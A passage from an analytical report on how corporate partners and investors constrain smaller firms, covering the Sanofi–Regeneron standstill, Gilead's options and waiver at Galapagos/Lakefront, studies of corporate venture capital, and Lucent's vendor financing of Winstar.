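The standstill probably mattered most in the early years. At $26 a share, Regeneron was worth about $2 billion in 2007, which a company of Sanofi's size could easily have paid. By May 2020 it was worth about $64 billion, and the price alone would have deterred most buyers. Nobody outside Sanofi can say whether it would have bid without the standstill. Sanofi never made an attempt, but that is weak evidence that it had no interest, since the contract forbade it even to ask for permission in writing.

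The founders' votes seem to have mattered less. Holders with about a fifth of the votes could not have stopped Sanofi from reaching a majority if it had been free to buy shares on the market. Their shares were more useful combined with the standstill, because an outside bidder would have faced both the founders' votes and Sanofi's. Sanofi also could not sell its shares to a bidder that the board opposed.

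Drug sales gave Regeneron enough money to do without Sanofi. US regulators approved Eylea in November 2011, and Regeneron made its first annual profit in 2012. By September 2015, customers owed it $1.09 billion and Sanofi owed it $199 million, according to Regeneron's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2015). Unpaid bills on a single day are only a rough guide to income, but Regeneron clearly no longer depended on Sanofi's research payments when they ended two years later.

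The standstill barred Sanofi from bidding unless Regeneron invited a bid. Without that income, Regeneron might have run short of cash and invited one. Success alone was not enough either, since Genentech was highly profitable when Roche bought the rest of it. Regeneron needed the contract to stop Sanofi from buying it while it was cheap, and the drugs to be able to refuse new terms later.

The two causes are connected because the contract left Eylea outside the alliance. If Sanofi's option had covered every drug Regeneron made, as Gilead's later option covered almost all of Galapagos's pipeline, Regeneron might have had to share the income that made it independent.

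## Galapagos and Gilead, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Gilead Sciences, an American company best known for its HIV medicines, paid about $5 billion to Galapagos, a Belgian drug company. Gilead promised not to take Galapagos over for ten years. It also obtained options on almost every drug Galapagos had or would develop in that time, whereas Sanofi's rights at Regeneron had covered only antibodies. Gilead has kept its promise so far, and Galapagos still has no majority owner. But by 2026 Galapagos needed Gilead's agreement to spend its own cash freely.

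### The July 2019 terms

Gilead (2019) announced that it would pay Galapagos $3.95 billion upfront and invest $1.1 billion in new shares, so all the money went to Galapagos. The upfront payment alone was about twenty times what Novo later paid Septerna. Gilead bought the shares at €140.59 each, 20% above their average price over the previous 30 days. This raised its stake from about 12.3% to 22%, and Galapagos planned to ask its shareholders to approve warrants that would let Gilead raise its stake to as much as 29.9%. Gilead could also nominate two Galapagos directors.

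Under the standstill, Gilead could not seek to acquire Galapagos or hold more than 29.9% of its shares for ten years, with limited exceptions. The companies included this promise in the headlines of their announcement. They also said Galapagos would fund and lead its work "autonomously" until the end of Phase 2, the mid-stage trials that test whether a drug seems to help patients.

Galapagos had more than 500 scientists, six drugs in clinical trials and over 20 at earlier stages. Gilead obtained a licence to the lung drug GLPG1690, which was already in final-stage trials, and an option on the US rights to an arthritis drug, GLPG1972. For every other drug, including those not yet invented, Gilead could wait for the Phase 2 results before deciding whether to buy the rights outside Europe for $150 million. If it bought them, it would also share the remaining development costs equally with Galapagos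 and pay it royalties of 20% to 24% of sales. For drugs in clinical trials when the ten years ended, Gilead kept its option for up to three more years.

An older contract between the two companies covered filgotinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. Galapagos gained a larger role in selling the pill in Europe but had to pay half of the drug's future development costs instead of a fifth.

These were good terms, with royalties well above those of ALZA or Septerna. Galapagos chose its own projects, and Gilead could not pressure it by delaying payments, because Gilead had paid most of the money in advance. But Galapagos could no longer keep a successful drug for itself outside Europe unless Gilead turned the drug down.

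### How the options limited Galapagos

A standstill restricts what a senior partner can do as a shareholder, but it does not affect the partner's licences and options, which can limit a company even when nobody is trying to buy it.

Galapagos had less to offer other partners. It could not promise another drug company the US rights to an early project, because Gilead might claim them after Phase 2. It could offer the European rights or wait for Gilead to decline. If it waited, the other company would know that Gilead had seen the trial results and declined to pay $150 million, and would probably offer less.

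Gilead's options also made it harder for Galapagos to buy drugs from others, because they covered future programmes wherever they came from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drug costs $300 million and has a 40% chance of succeeding in Phase 2. It is worth $1 billion if it succeeds, three-quarters of that outside Europe, and nothing if it fails. Before the cost of the trial, the drug is worth $400 million on average, so most companies would buy it.

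Galapagos would have to assume that Gilead would exercise its option whenever the drug succeeded. Galapagos would then have European rights worth $250 million, the $150 million fee, and royalties worth perhaps another $250 million. The drug would therefore be worth $650 million to Galapagos if it succeeded and $260 million on average, allowing for the chance of failure, which is less than the price. Galapagos would lose such a drug to a rival bidder, so it could only buy drugs that others had undervalued. Gilead's upfront payment had compensated Galapagos for this in advance, but it didn't make later purchases any more attractive.

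A company in this position can still try to split in two, for example to separate its cash from a risky line of research. But if the options follow the drugs into the new company, the new company is bound by them too. Galapagos needed Gilead's consent to free one half from the options, and Gilead could ask for something in exchange.

Gilead therefore had considerable influence over Galapagos's cash without directly controlling it. Gilead could claim the drugs that came from Galapagos's spending on research or purchases, and the money Galapagos saved earned only interest. Galapagos apparently also needed Gilead's agreement to pay the money out to shareholders, because the 2026 waiver specifically permitted share buybacks.

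The standstill applied only to Gilead, so other companies could bid for Galapagos. But a bidder would have been paying for drugs that Gilead had options on in most of the world, and it would have had to deal with Gilead as the largest shareholder. The options therefore gave Galapagos some protection against a takeover, though its shareholders might have preferred an offer.

### Failed drugs and new strategies

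The first setback came in August 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve filgotinib for rheumatoid arthritis. The agency wanted data from studies of the drug's effect on sperm and had concerns about the balance of benefits and risks at the higher dose. That December, Gilead stopped seeking US approval for this use. The companies agreed that Galapagos would take over the drug in Europe and Gilead would contribute €160 million towards the cost.

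Of the two other advanced drugs, GLPG1972 failed its arthritis trial in October 2020, and the companies stopped the final-stage trials of GLPG1690 in February 2021 because its benefits no longer seemed to justify its risks. Within 20 months of the deal, Galapagos had lost the largest market for one of its three leading drugs and almost all hope for the other two, while Gilead kept its options on later drugs.

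Galapagos changed direction under Paul Stoffels, a former head of research at Johnson & Johnson who became chief executive in 2022. That year the company bought CellPoint, a Dutch firm, to enter cell therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. In January 2024 it transferred the filgotinib business to the Italian company Alfasigma.

In January 2025 Galapagos announced that it would split into two listed companies. One would keep the cell therapy work, and the other would receive about €2.45 billion in cash to buy new medicines. Gilead agreed to give up its options on the cell therapy drugs in exchange for single-digit royalties on some of them. The 2019 agreement would move to the company with the cash, which would therefore have been subject to Gilead's options from the start.

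Galapagos shelved the split in May 2025, replaced Stoffels with Henry Gosebruch, and began to look at alternatives for the cell therapy business. Gilead had already accepted its part of the plan, so Gilead's rights probably don't explain the reversal. The related reorganisation still cost €131.6 million in the first half of that year, according to the *Form 6-K* (2026) of Lakefront Biotherapeutics, as Galapagos has been called since May 2026. About a third of that was severance pay, and another third went on ending collaborations early.

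Galapagos began to close its cell therapy operations in January 2026, after writing off €228 million of their value. It had 558 employees in June 2025 and 196 a year later. Its spending on research and development fell by 80%, from €278 million in the first half of 2025 to €56 million in the first half of 2026.

The accounts also indicate roughly when the research Gilead had paid for ended. Part of the 2019 upfront payment was for exclusive access to Galapagos's drug discovery platform, and Galapagos had been recording that part as revenue gradually. In mid-2025 it still had about €950 million to record. By the end of the year it had recorded all of it, presumably because little discovery work remained for Gilead to access. This produced a profit of €321 million for 2025, although Galapagos spent €189 million more cash on its operations than it took in.

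### Who bought Ouro

At the end of 2025 Galapagos had almost €3 billion and very few drugs. On 23 March 2026 Gilead agreed to buy Ouro Medicines, a private American company with an experimental treatment, gamgertamig, that directs the immune system's T cells against the cells that produce harmful antibodies in autoimmune diseases. The same day Galapagos (2026) announced that it was in advanced talks to join the project and that the proposed structure would give it better financial terms and more flexibility.

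Gilead completed the purchase on 3 June, and a framework agreement between the partners took effect. A day later Lakefront, as Galapagos was by then called, acquired the Ouro company, with its 25 employees and its facilities. Gilead licensed Ouro's drugs to Lakefront on terms that divided the work, costs and income.

| Part of the deal | Lakefront | Gilead |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront price of $1.675 billion | Pays half, $837.5 million | Pays half |
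| Further payments of up to $500 million to Ouro's former owners | Pays half | Pays half |
| Gamgertamig's early and mid-stage trials | Runs them and pays for them, under agreed plans and budgets | Has a say in the plans and budgets |
| Final trials before approval | Pays half | Pays half |
| Sales outside Greater China | Receives royalties of 20% to 23% | Sells the drug and pays the selling costs |
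| Three other drugs not yet tested in people | Develops them | May take half the profits for $75 million each, once they work in patients |

Keymed Biosciences, the Chinese company that originally licensed gamgertamig to Ouro, keeps the rights in Greater China and receives royalties of 7% to 14% on sales elsewhere. Lakefront pays half of those royalties. If both sets of royalties rise together as sales grow, Lakefront will keep about 16% of sales. It must also pay a quarter of the milestone payments to Keymed, which could total $610 million.

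Gilead benefited from the deal. For half the purchase price, it obtained the right to sell a promising drug almost worldwide, with Galapagos paying for the next trials. Much of Galapagos's cash had come from Gilead in 2019. Kartal Allen (2026), writing in the trade press, called the structure atypical and saw the deal as deepening the companies' ties.

Lakefront gained a drug it might not have been able to buy alone. If it had paid the full $1.675 billion for Ouro, Gilead could have taken the rights outside Europe for $150 million and royalties under their 2019 agreement. Sharing the purchase reduced Lakefront's risk, but Lakefront also gave up the right to sell the drug in Europe, which it would have kept under that agreement. Fierce Biotech's *Gilead's $2.2B Ouro buyout delivers autoimmune T-cell engager, new purpose for Galapagos* suggested that the company could have a purpose again.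 If so, Gilead largely chose that purpose, because Lakefront's leading project is now a drug that Gilead bought and will sell.

### What Gilead released

In the framework agreement, Gilead also waived some of its rights under the 2019 agreement. Lakefront may now spend at least $500 million of its own cash on acquiring or developing drugs that Gilead has no claim to. Its half of the Ouro purchase does not count towards this amount. Lakefront may also spend any cash that the $500 million generates on the same terms, which may be why the company writes "at least" in some places and "up to" in others.

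Lakefront can use up to $150 million of the $500 million for buybacks, dividends and other payments to shareholders. Gilead's consent was one condition for a buyback. Galapagos (2026) noted in its first-quarter results that a buyback also depended on distributable reserves, the profits and other funds from which a company may legally pay its shareholders. In April, shareholders had authorised the company to buy back up to 10% of its shares.

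At the exchange rate of June 2026, $500 million was about €439 million, or a fifth of the €2.24 billion that Lakefront held at the end of that month. Lakefront forecasts that it will have at least €1.6 billion left after funding gamgertamig and its other current drugs until gamgertamig is first approved. More than €1.1 billion of that is apparently still subject to the 2019 agreement. Lakefront can invest that money in drugs too, but Gilead may then claim them.

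This gives Lakefront a reason to look for drugs that Gilead would like. Gosebruch told shareholders in August that the relationship could be a competitive advantage, particularly for opportunities that fit Gilead's portfolio. Pursuing those opportunities is sensible under this contract, but it means the contract can influence Lakefront's choice of projects without any instructions from Gilead. Lakefront therefore has less control over its research agenda than its formal right to choose projects suggests.

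Lakefront also has less freedom in its main project than Galapagos had in 2019. Galapagos ran all its early trials autonomously, while Lakefront runs the early trials of gamgertamig under plans and budgets agreed with Gilead. In the same deal, Lakefront gained control over a fifth of its cash and accepted closer cooperation on most of its research. Because the companies negotiated all the terms together, outsiders cannot tell how much Lakefront conceded for the waiver.

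Lakefront first used the released money for a €50 million buyback, which it launched on 9 June. Lakefront Biotherapeutics (2026) reported in November that it had bought 1.99 million shares at an average of €25.19 and had decided to spend another €50 million. It announced the second programme on 16 November and was buying shares by 24 November (Lakefront Biotherapeutics, 2026). Together the two programmes will use more than three-quarters of the $150 million limit. Lakefront reported no new drug purchase with the rest of the released money in its November results, though it had had only five months to find one. It expects to have at least €2 billion at the end of 2026.

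Unlike Sanofi's standstill at Regeneron, Gilead's promise not to bid has a fixed end date, in 2029. If gamgertamig does well, final trials that should start in 2027 may be producing results around the time Gilead becomes free to bid, and Gilead will know the drug as well as Lakefront does.

### Whether the drugs or the contract caused the decline

Lakefront's shares closed June 2026 at €26.22, 81% below the price Gilead paid in 2019. Drug failures can explain most of that fall. Gilead's options did not make filgotinib less safe or GLPG1972 less effective, and Gilead also lost a great deal of money on these drugs.

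Gilead also had little to do with the later failures. Galapagos chose cell therapy freely, and it worked out badly. Fierce Biotech reports that Gilead agreed to pay $7.8 billion for Arcellx, another cell therapy company, in February 2026, a month after Galapagos began to close its own operations. So Gilead was still interested in cell therapy, but not interested enough in Galapagos's version to rescue it.

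The last of Galapagos's own drugs in clinical trials, GLPG3667, worked in a skin and muscle disease but failed a lupus trial. Lakefront dropped it in November 2026 after studying the market and competition and talking to potential partners. The options may have made those partners less interested, but the company did not give that as a reason.

Gilead's money also kept the company in business. Unlike Repligen when Lilly left, Galapagos could afford to start again, because it still had nearly €3 billion after losing its three leading drugs and its cell therapy business. If it had refused the deal, it would not have been bound by Gilead's rights, but it might not have survived. But with so much cash, Galapagos didn't have to convince new investors that its plans made sense, which may have let it pursue weak ideas for longer.

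The options do more to explain the slow recovery. From 2021 Galapagos had billions of euros and few good drugs. Companies in that position usually buy some, but the options reduced what almost any drug was worth to Galapagos. The best evidence that this was an obstacle is that the company sought relief from Gilead in both the 2025 split and the Ouro deal. Gosebruch listed the waiver as one of the three main benefits of buying Ouro. Managers have an interest in making a deal sound valuable, but they would hardly have asked twice for relief from a contract that made no difference.

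In June 2025 the stock market valued Galapagos at about €1.57 billion, half of the €3.09 billion it held in cash and investments. Investors evidently did not expect to see much of that money. They may have thought that Gilead's rights made it hard to use, or that the managers would spend it on more drugs that failed. The low share price is weak evidence that Gilead's rights reduced the company's value, because many unsuccessful biotech firms with no such partner also trade below the value of their cash.

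If the options had been the main reason for the low price, the waiver should have raised it. At the end of 2025 the company's market value was 62% of its cash. Six months later it was 77%, but by then Lakefront had spent about €730 million on Ouro. Adding Ouro to the cash at its purchase price brings the figure to 58%, slightly lower than at the end of 2025. This doesn't support the view that investors mainly feared Gilead's contract, but it isn't a clean test, because too much else changed in those months and the waiver freed only a fifth of the cash.

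In April 2025 Galapagos gave an early-stage drug for immune diseases, along with a €20 million loan, to a new company now called Coultreon. A year later Coultreon raised $125 million to develop the drug. Investors were willing to back a Galapagos invention once it belonged to a different company. Freedom from Gilead's options could be part of the reason, but so could new managers or a company with a single purpose.

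Lakefront's loan became a 29% stake in Coultreon, close to the maximum Gilead may hold in Lakefront. Lakefront reports that the stake gives it no significant influence over Coultreon, because it has no vote on the board and no real part in the company's decisions. Similarly, Gilead's influence over Lakefront comes much more from the 2019 agreement than from the size of its stake.

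## Start-ups funded by corporate venture capital

Corporate venture capital is minority investment in start-ups by an operating company rather than a financial fund. The sums are usually far smaller than what Gilead paid Galapagos. *Dancing with the Giants* (Wang 2024) estimates that Google's venture arm made 120 such investments in 2021, totalling about $1.8 billion. Corporations took part in about a fifth of all venture-funded deals that year.

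A financial fund earns money only if it can sell its shares at a profit. A corporation wants a profit too, but it may also be the start-up's customer, supplier or competitor, or hope to buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for example, sell computing power to AI labs in which they own shares. A corporation also learns about the start-up's technology during due diligence, the investigation an investor makes before it commits money, and it keeps that knowledge even if it decides not to invest.

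| | Financial venture fund | Corporate investor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Outside investors, who commit it in advance | Usually the parent company's own cash |
| Main aim | To sell its shares at a profit | Often access to technology, as well as profit |
| Managers' pay | Typically includes 20% to 30% of the fund's profits | Seldom includes a share of profits |
| Board seat | Usually takes one | Often prefers not to |

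Some corporations avoid board seats because a director has a legal duty to act in the start-up's interest, which may conflict with the corporation's own. They can avoid this conflict by sending an observer, who attends meetings but has no vote. In a survey of corporate fund managers that Wang cites, most wanted a board seat or an observer. About half required notice of any takeover bid for the start-up, so that they could make a counter-offer, and 12% required a right of first refusal over such bids.

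The investor often becomes the buyer. *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* (Benson and Ziedonis, 2010) examined the start-ups that 61 leading corporate investors bought between 1987 and 2003. The buyer had already invested in one in five of them. Buying start-ups they had already backed lost value for the buyers' shareholders, while the same companies did well when they bought other start-ups, so inside knowledge did not lead to better deals.

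### When start-ups accept a corporate investor

*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) followed 701 American technology start-ups that first raised venture funding between 1979 and 1995. It covered 4,077 funding rounds up to 2003, each a separate sale of shares to investors. Corporations invested in about one round in five, and 55% of the start-ups had a corporate investor at some point. Financial funds took part in 84% of the rounds that included a corporation, so few start-ups relied on a corporation alone.

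Katila and colleagues estimated how much the probability of having a corporate investor changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample. A larger funding round increased the probability by 10%. A later round and an industry that needs expensive factories each increased it by 4%, and an industry where trade secrets protect inventions well increased it by 2%. The strength of patent protection made no significant difference.

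They conclude that start-ups accept corporate money when they need something that few others can supply and have a way to protect themselves. One way is to wait until a later round, when the start-up has usually settled on a strategy and turned its technology into a product, which is harder to copy than an idea. By then it also tends to have financial investors who can object if the corporation behaves badly.

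These effects are fairly small and may have other explanations. Large rounds need more investors, so corporations might appear in them more often even if start-ups had no preference. Corporations may also prefer later rounds because older start-ups are easier to judge. Records of completed deals cannot show whether the start-up or the investor chose to wait.

Katila and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of motive. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up that takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". One entrepreneur let a large company resell the start-up's product but would not let it invest or take a board seat. This arrangement probably works best for a start-up that mainly needs customers, because it can get help with sales through an ordinary contract. Start-ups in industries that spend heavily on advertising were no more likely than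 others to have a corporate investor.

### Patents and competitors

Surprisingly, patents made no difference, even though they are the most obvious legal protection against copying. One reason may be that Katila and colleagues counted all corporate investors together, whether or not they competed with the start-up.

*Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) looked at competition more directly, using a sample of 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s. A corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention targeted its own industry if legal protection for inventions was weak, and more likely if it was strong.

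Disclosure can explain both results. A corporation will not pay for an invention it knows nothing about, so the founders have to describe it first. If the corporation sells similar products and could legally copy the invention, the founders have good reason to keep it secret, and a deal that might have benefited both sides doesn't happen. A strong patent lets the founders describe the invention. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* suggests that the same problem may affect research alliances and licensing.

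Strong patents may therefore attract competitors as investors but put off corporations that hoped to learn from the start-up for free. These effects could roughly cancel out, which would explain why Katila and colleagues found no overall effect, but this is a guess. They suggest another reason, which is that a patent publishes the invention, and a young firm may depend on surprising its competitors. With a trade secret, the start-up can choose who learns about the invention and when.

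### Protection from other investors

Not every start-up can use these defences. Some need money before they have a product, and in many industries trade secrets offer little protection. *How Do Social Defenses Work?* (Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, 2014) used nearly the same sample to test whether a start-up's existing financial investors could protect it instead.

A well-connected fund can punish a corporation that cheats one of the fund's start-ups. It can keep the corporation out of future deals and warn other investors, who are likely to believe it. Hallen and colleagues measured each fund's connections by which other funds it had invested alongside, giving more weight to those that were well connected themselves.

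On average, connections had little effect. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 4% more corporate investors in a round. The effect was much larger for vulnerable start-ups. Having well-connected rather than poorly connected investors raised the expected number of corporate investors by 58% in early rounds and by 99% in industries with weak trade secrets, compared with 9% for a start-up with average protection from both timing and trade secrecy. The average round had only 0.29 corporate investors, so even if that number doubled, most start-ups would still have none.

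The 99% figure is also fragile. It comes from the study's fullest statistical model, and a simpler one shows no sign that connections matter more where secrecy is weak. The result for early rounds holds in both models, but a fund's reputation could also explain it. When a start-up has little to show, a corporation may invest because a famous fund has already judged it to be good. Hallen and colleagues argue against this explanation because an endorsement should add to a start-up's other defences rather than replace them. But the explanation is still hard to rule out for very young firms, whose quality is the most uncertain.

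A separate analysis of 11,132 possible pairs of start-ups and corporations gives more support to the idea that well-connected funds protect start-ups. The funds made the most difference when the corporation was in the start-up's own industry and so had more to gain from copying it. It isn't obvious why the funds would matter more to competitors if they were only vouching for quality. However, many corporations invest in start-ups only occasionally, so they have less to fear from being left out of future deals.

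Hallen and colleagues also found that, compared with distant funds, funds based near a start-up were associated with 45% fewer corporate investors where the start-up was at its earliest stage, and 59% fewer where trade secrets were weakest. They had expected nearby funds to help a start-up find suitable corporate investors. Neurex, a Californian drug firm with a prominent local fund among its first investors, raised money only from financial funds until it went public in 1993. Vivid Semiconductor, in Arizona, had prominent investors in California and later accepted money from a corporation, Amkor Electronics.

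Perhaps nearby funds distrust corporations and see the founders often enough to talk them out of such deals. Several investors told the researchers that they distrusted corporations, and one interviewee said a corporate investor could make a start-up look "in the pocket of the corporation". But Hallen and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

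### Board seats and share prices

Some start-ups take money from a competitor and then limit what that competitor can do. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (Masulis and Nahata, 2009) studied 177 start-ups that had corporate investors and went public between 1996 and 2001. The start-ups' prospectuses disclosed who owned the shares and who sat on the board. Some start-ups had several corporate investors, so the sample contains 273 start-up and investor pairs.

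Masulis and Nahata compared each start-up's products with those of the investor's parent company, using a directory with more than 3,000 product codes. The two companies counted as competitors if they shared a code at the most detailed level. If they matched only at a broader level, they usually counted as complementary, meaning each might gain from the other's success. By this measure, 45% of the investors were competitors and 52% were complementary.

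The median start-up had a board of seven, with two seats for financial funds and none for corporate investors. Competitors received a smaller share of the seats than other corporate investors, even after controlling for the size of their investment and shareholding. Founders and managers kept more seats when a competitor had invested. Corporations that led the investment received a seat about 70% of the time, whereas financial funds that led almost always received one.

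Stake size does not explain the difference in board power. Corporate investors with a board seat held about 12% of the shares on average and those without one held about 8%, almost identical to the figures for financial funds. Start-ups and their other investors evidently considered a 12% stake more dangerous when a corporation held it than when a fund did.

Competitors also paid more for their shares. In Wang's later and much larger sample, corporate investors in general paid a similar premium. When a corporation was the only investor in a deal, it accepted a valuation about 13% higher than other investors did in start-ups at the same stage, and about 5% higher than others did in the same start-up and round. At a higher valuation, the start-up gives up fewer shares for the same money. Founders may demand this as compensation for the risk, or the corporation may value the access more than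 a financial fund would.

Start-ups that accept money from a competitor may have no better offer, or may want the credibility of a well-known investor. But the sample includes only start-ups that went public, so it cannot show how often such deals end badly. Masulis and Nahata reply that competitors make up nearly half of the investors in the sample, so their involvement cannot have prevented many successes. Their argument is weaker because no one knows how many start-ups accepted a competitor's money in the first place.

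A board seat can matter even if it carries few votes, as one dispute shows. In July 2002 CCBN, an American company that handled investor communications online, accused Thomson Financial, then its largest investor, of using confidential information from CCBN's board meetings to compete with it. Masulis and Nahata quote CCBN's announcement, which gives only CCBN's side. If the accusation was true, Thomson could harm CCBN just by attending the meetings, without winning a vote. Limiting a competitor to one seat would not have prevented this, and an observer could have learned just as much.

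Founders can lose control even when corporations are kept off the board. In 41% of the start-ups Masulis and Nahata studied, a founder was no longer chief executive by the time of the share offering. They note that financial funds often use their power to bring in professional managers. A start-up that relies on financial funds for protection from a corporation accepts the funds' authority instead, though a fund usually has no competing product to protect.

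### Evidence that corporate money helps

Ivanov and Xie (2010), in *Do Corporate Venture Capitalists Add Value to Start‐Up Firms?*, found that start-ups with corporate backing had higher valuations when they went public. The benefit was concentrated among start-ups whose business fitted the investing company's strategy. The support corporations offered varied by industry, and purely financial funds could not always have supplied it.

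These comparisons have a selection problem, because corporations may pick better start-ups. Wang tries to solve it with data on 62,065 start-ups and 1,941 corporate funds between 1982 and 2023, although only 395 of the funds had the detailed accounts that the method needs. Corporate funds usually invest their parent's cash, so they can invest more after the parent has had a good year. If a company makes both televisions and computer chips, for example, strong television sales give it more money for chip start-ups, regardless of how promising those start-ups are. Wang uses such changes in cash, combined with each start-up's predicted chance of attracting that investor, to estimate the effect of the investment itself.

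On average, corporate investment made a start-up less likely to fail and more likely to go public. When Wang controlled for the total money the start-up raised that year, the effect on failure was no longer significant, but the effect on going public remained. Struggling start-ups therefore seem to gain mainly from the cash, and stronger ones from the corporation's other help. Earlier studies that Wang reviews had mixed results on whether corporate investment makes going public more likely, and some also found that start-ups with corporate investors innovated more.

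The direction of Wang's results is more believable than their size. According to the estimates, raising the chance of a corporate investment by one percentage point raises the chance of going public by 2.87 points. At that rate, going from no chance of an investment to certainty would raise the chance of going public by 287 points, which is impossible. The method may still identify the right direction, but the estimates are not a sound basis for predicting what an investment will do for a particular start-up.

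If the benefit depends on how well the two businesses fit, choosing an investor is difficult for start-ups. The corporation with the most useful factories, customers and expertise often sells products that the start-up could threaten. It also has the most reason to care about what the start-up builds next.

### Losing secrets and losing control of the agenda

The studies of patents, secrecy and well-connected funds are mostly about whether a corporation will copy a start-up's invention, which is a separate question from whether it will control the start-up's research agenda. A start-up can keep every secret and still drop a project because its largest customer, which is also its investor, wants something else. It can also lose its secrets to an investor that has never tried to influence its research.

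Corporations are fairly open about wanting influence over start-ups, which they can gain without theft. An executive at a chemical company told Katila and colleagues that an investment let the company steer a start-up in useful directions, far more than an ordinary research contract would allow. Another corporate investor said that owning shares helped the corporation negotiate contracts with start-ups and gave it a say in product development.

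A start-up may also change direction without pressure from its investor. Wang points out that founders may do better by building products that suit the help their investor offers. If the investor has a large sales force for hospital equipment, the start-up has a good reason to design for hospitals, even if its founders had planned for another market. This may be a sensible business decision, but over several years it can redirect the start-up much as an instruction from the investor would.

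Wang's study of patents comes closest to measuring this. Wang sorts each start-up's patents by whether they relate to the investor's own markets and whether they are disruptive, meaning they belong to fast-changing areas where new technology is replacing old. Wang counts a patent as disruptive if it scores in the top 10% on a measure based on the patents' wording.

When corporations invested early, before the first large funding round, start-ups later filed fewer disruptive patents related to the investor's markets, but not significantly fewer patents of any other kind. When corporations invested late, start-ups filed more patents outside the investor's markets. There is weak evidence that they also filed slightly more patents that complemented the investor's existing technology. A corporation that wanted to protect its products while learning about new fields would want roughly this pattern.

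The same early investments made start-ups more likely to fail and less likely to go public. Wang concludes that early corporate money can suppress competition, because fewer start-ups should have failed if corporations had only been redirecting them towards more profitable work. The benefits of corporate investment were also smaller when the investor was among the industry's most active 10% of corporate investors, perhaps because founders had fewer alternatives.

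The patent results could also reflect secrecy. A start-up that distrusts its investor may stop patenting in the investor's field to avoid publishing its work there, so its patent count would fall even though it was still pursuing its own agenda. Secrecy cannot easily explain the higher failure rate, but a start-up that received money because its investor had an unusually good year might fail when the next year was worse. Wang's paper is the best evidence on this question so far, but it is a single working paper and contains no direct observations of decisions inside start-ups.

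A confidentiality agreement or a patent can protect a start-up's design, but neither can stop an investor from asking for a different product or declining to buy the current one. Waiting to take corporate money should reduce both risks, because a company with customers and a settled strategy is harder to copy and harder to redirect. Wang's contrast between early and late investments supports this. Financial investors can also help if they have enough votes to oppose the corporation, but the start-up may still depend on the corporation's orders or factories.

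### How long the support lasts

A start-up that has adapted its work to a corporate investor also depends on that investor staying interested. Ma (2020), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, found that corporations tend to start venture funds after their own innovation has weakened. They choose start-ups that work on similar technology but know things the corporation doesn't, and use what they learn in their own products. When their own innovation recovers, they close the fund.

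Corporations therefore appear to use these funds mainly to fix weaknesses in their own research, and they may end their support because that research has improved. A start-up that has taught its investor a great deal could be helping to end its own funding. The decision may have little to do with the start-up's performance, just as Hoechst's general change of direction contributed to the end of ImmuLogic's alliance.

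The corporation cannot take back money it has already paid for shares. But the start-ups in Katila and colleagues' sample raised money four or five times on average, so a corporation that closes its venture fund after the second round will not contribute to later ones. New investors may wonder why it left. If the start-up has designed its product around the corporation's factories or sales force, it may also have to find replacements for these.

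## Winstar, a telecom start-up financed by its supplier Lucent

Vendor financing means loans or equity from a supplier that the recipient spends largely on that supplier's products. AI labs now spend some of the money they get from cloud companies and chip makers this way. A supplier that lends, unlike a corporation that has bought shares, can ask for its money back, and if it lends in instalments it can also withhold the next one. During the telecom boom of 1998 to 2001, makers of network equipment lent billions of dollars to new phone and internet carriers to finance such purchases. The largest of these equipment makers was Lucent, an American company with revenue of $38.3 billion in 1999, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*.

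The American carrier Winstar, one of Lucent's borrowers, went bankrupt in April 2001. The lawsuit that followed made internal emails from both companies public. Researchers can use these emails to trace Lucent's pressure on Winstar from one payment to the next, which they could not do from signed contracts alone.

### Lending customers the money to buy

A supplier can afford to lend to riskier customers than a bank can. Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment, sells it for $100 million, and lends the customer the full price. If the customer repays only $60 million, the supplier has covered its costs, but a bank that lent $100 million would lose $40 million. This margin is realistic, since Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) puts the company's historical gross margin at 40% or more. The supplier can also often report the sale as revenue at once, while any loss on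 the loan comes later.

Under accounting rules, a supplier that lent to a customer with no other income could not report revenue from that customer until the customer paid or the supplier sold the loan, according to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. Lucent therefore had a reason to sell its loans and to avoid terms that made them harder to sell.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Lucent's financing commitments to customers were $7.2 billion in March 2000, about 19% of its sales in the previous fiscal year. Other figures range from $5.7 billion, in eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, to $8.1 billion, in InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*, probably because the sources count different things. Nortel, a Canadian rival, had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and cut them to $2.8 billion in three months. Motorola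 had $1.2 billion in March 2000. Cisco had lent only about $340 million by May 2000, though it offered customers $1.1 billion in 2001, mostly as leases, according to eWeek.

Lucent set aside $4 billion for bad debts and failed customer loans in the three fiscal years to September 2002. At the end of September 2001, customers had drawn $3.0 billion under its lending programme, and Lucent expected to lose $2.1 billion of that. Its rivals also lent to customers that went bankrupt. Nortel lent $150 million to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000, and the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Cisco had made $103 million in equipment loans to Convergent Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in the same month as Winstar, according to Treasury & Risk (2001).

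### The contracts of 1998 and 2000

Winstar carried phone calls and data by radio between antennas on its customers' roofs and its own hubs. It wanted to build a worldwide network but had never made money, losing $83 million in 1996 and $870 million in 2000. The bankruptcy court's opinion in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* (Rosenthal, 2005) and the appeals court's opinion in *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009) describe its dealings with Lucent in detail.

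In October 1998 Lucent and Winstar signed two linked contracts. Under the first, Lucent offered Winstar a credit line of up to $2 billion to build its network, secured by nearly all of Winstar's assets. Under the second, Lucent promised to build the network and hand it over ready for use. Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges of up to $3 million a year.

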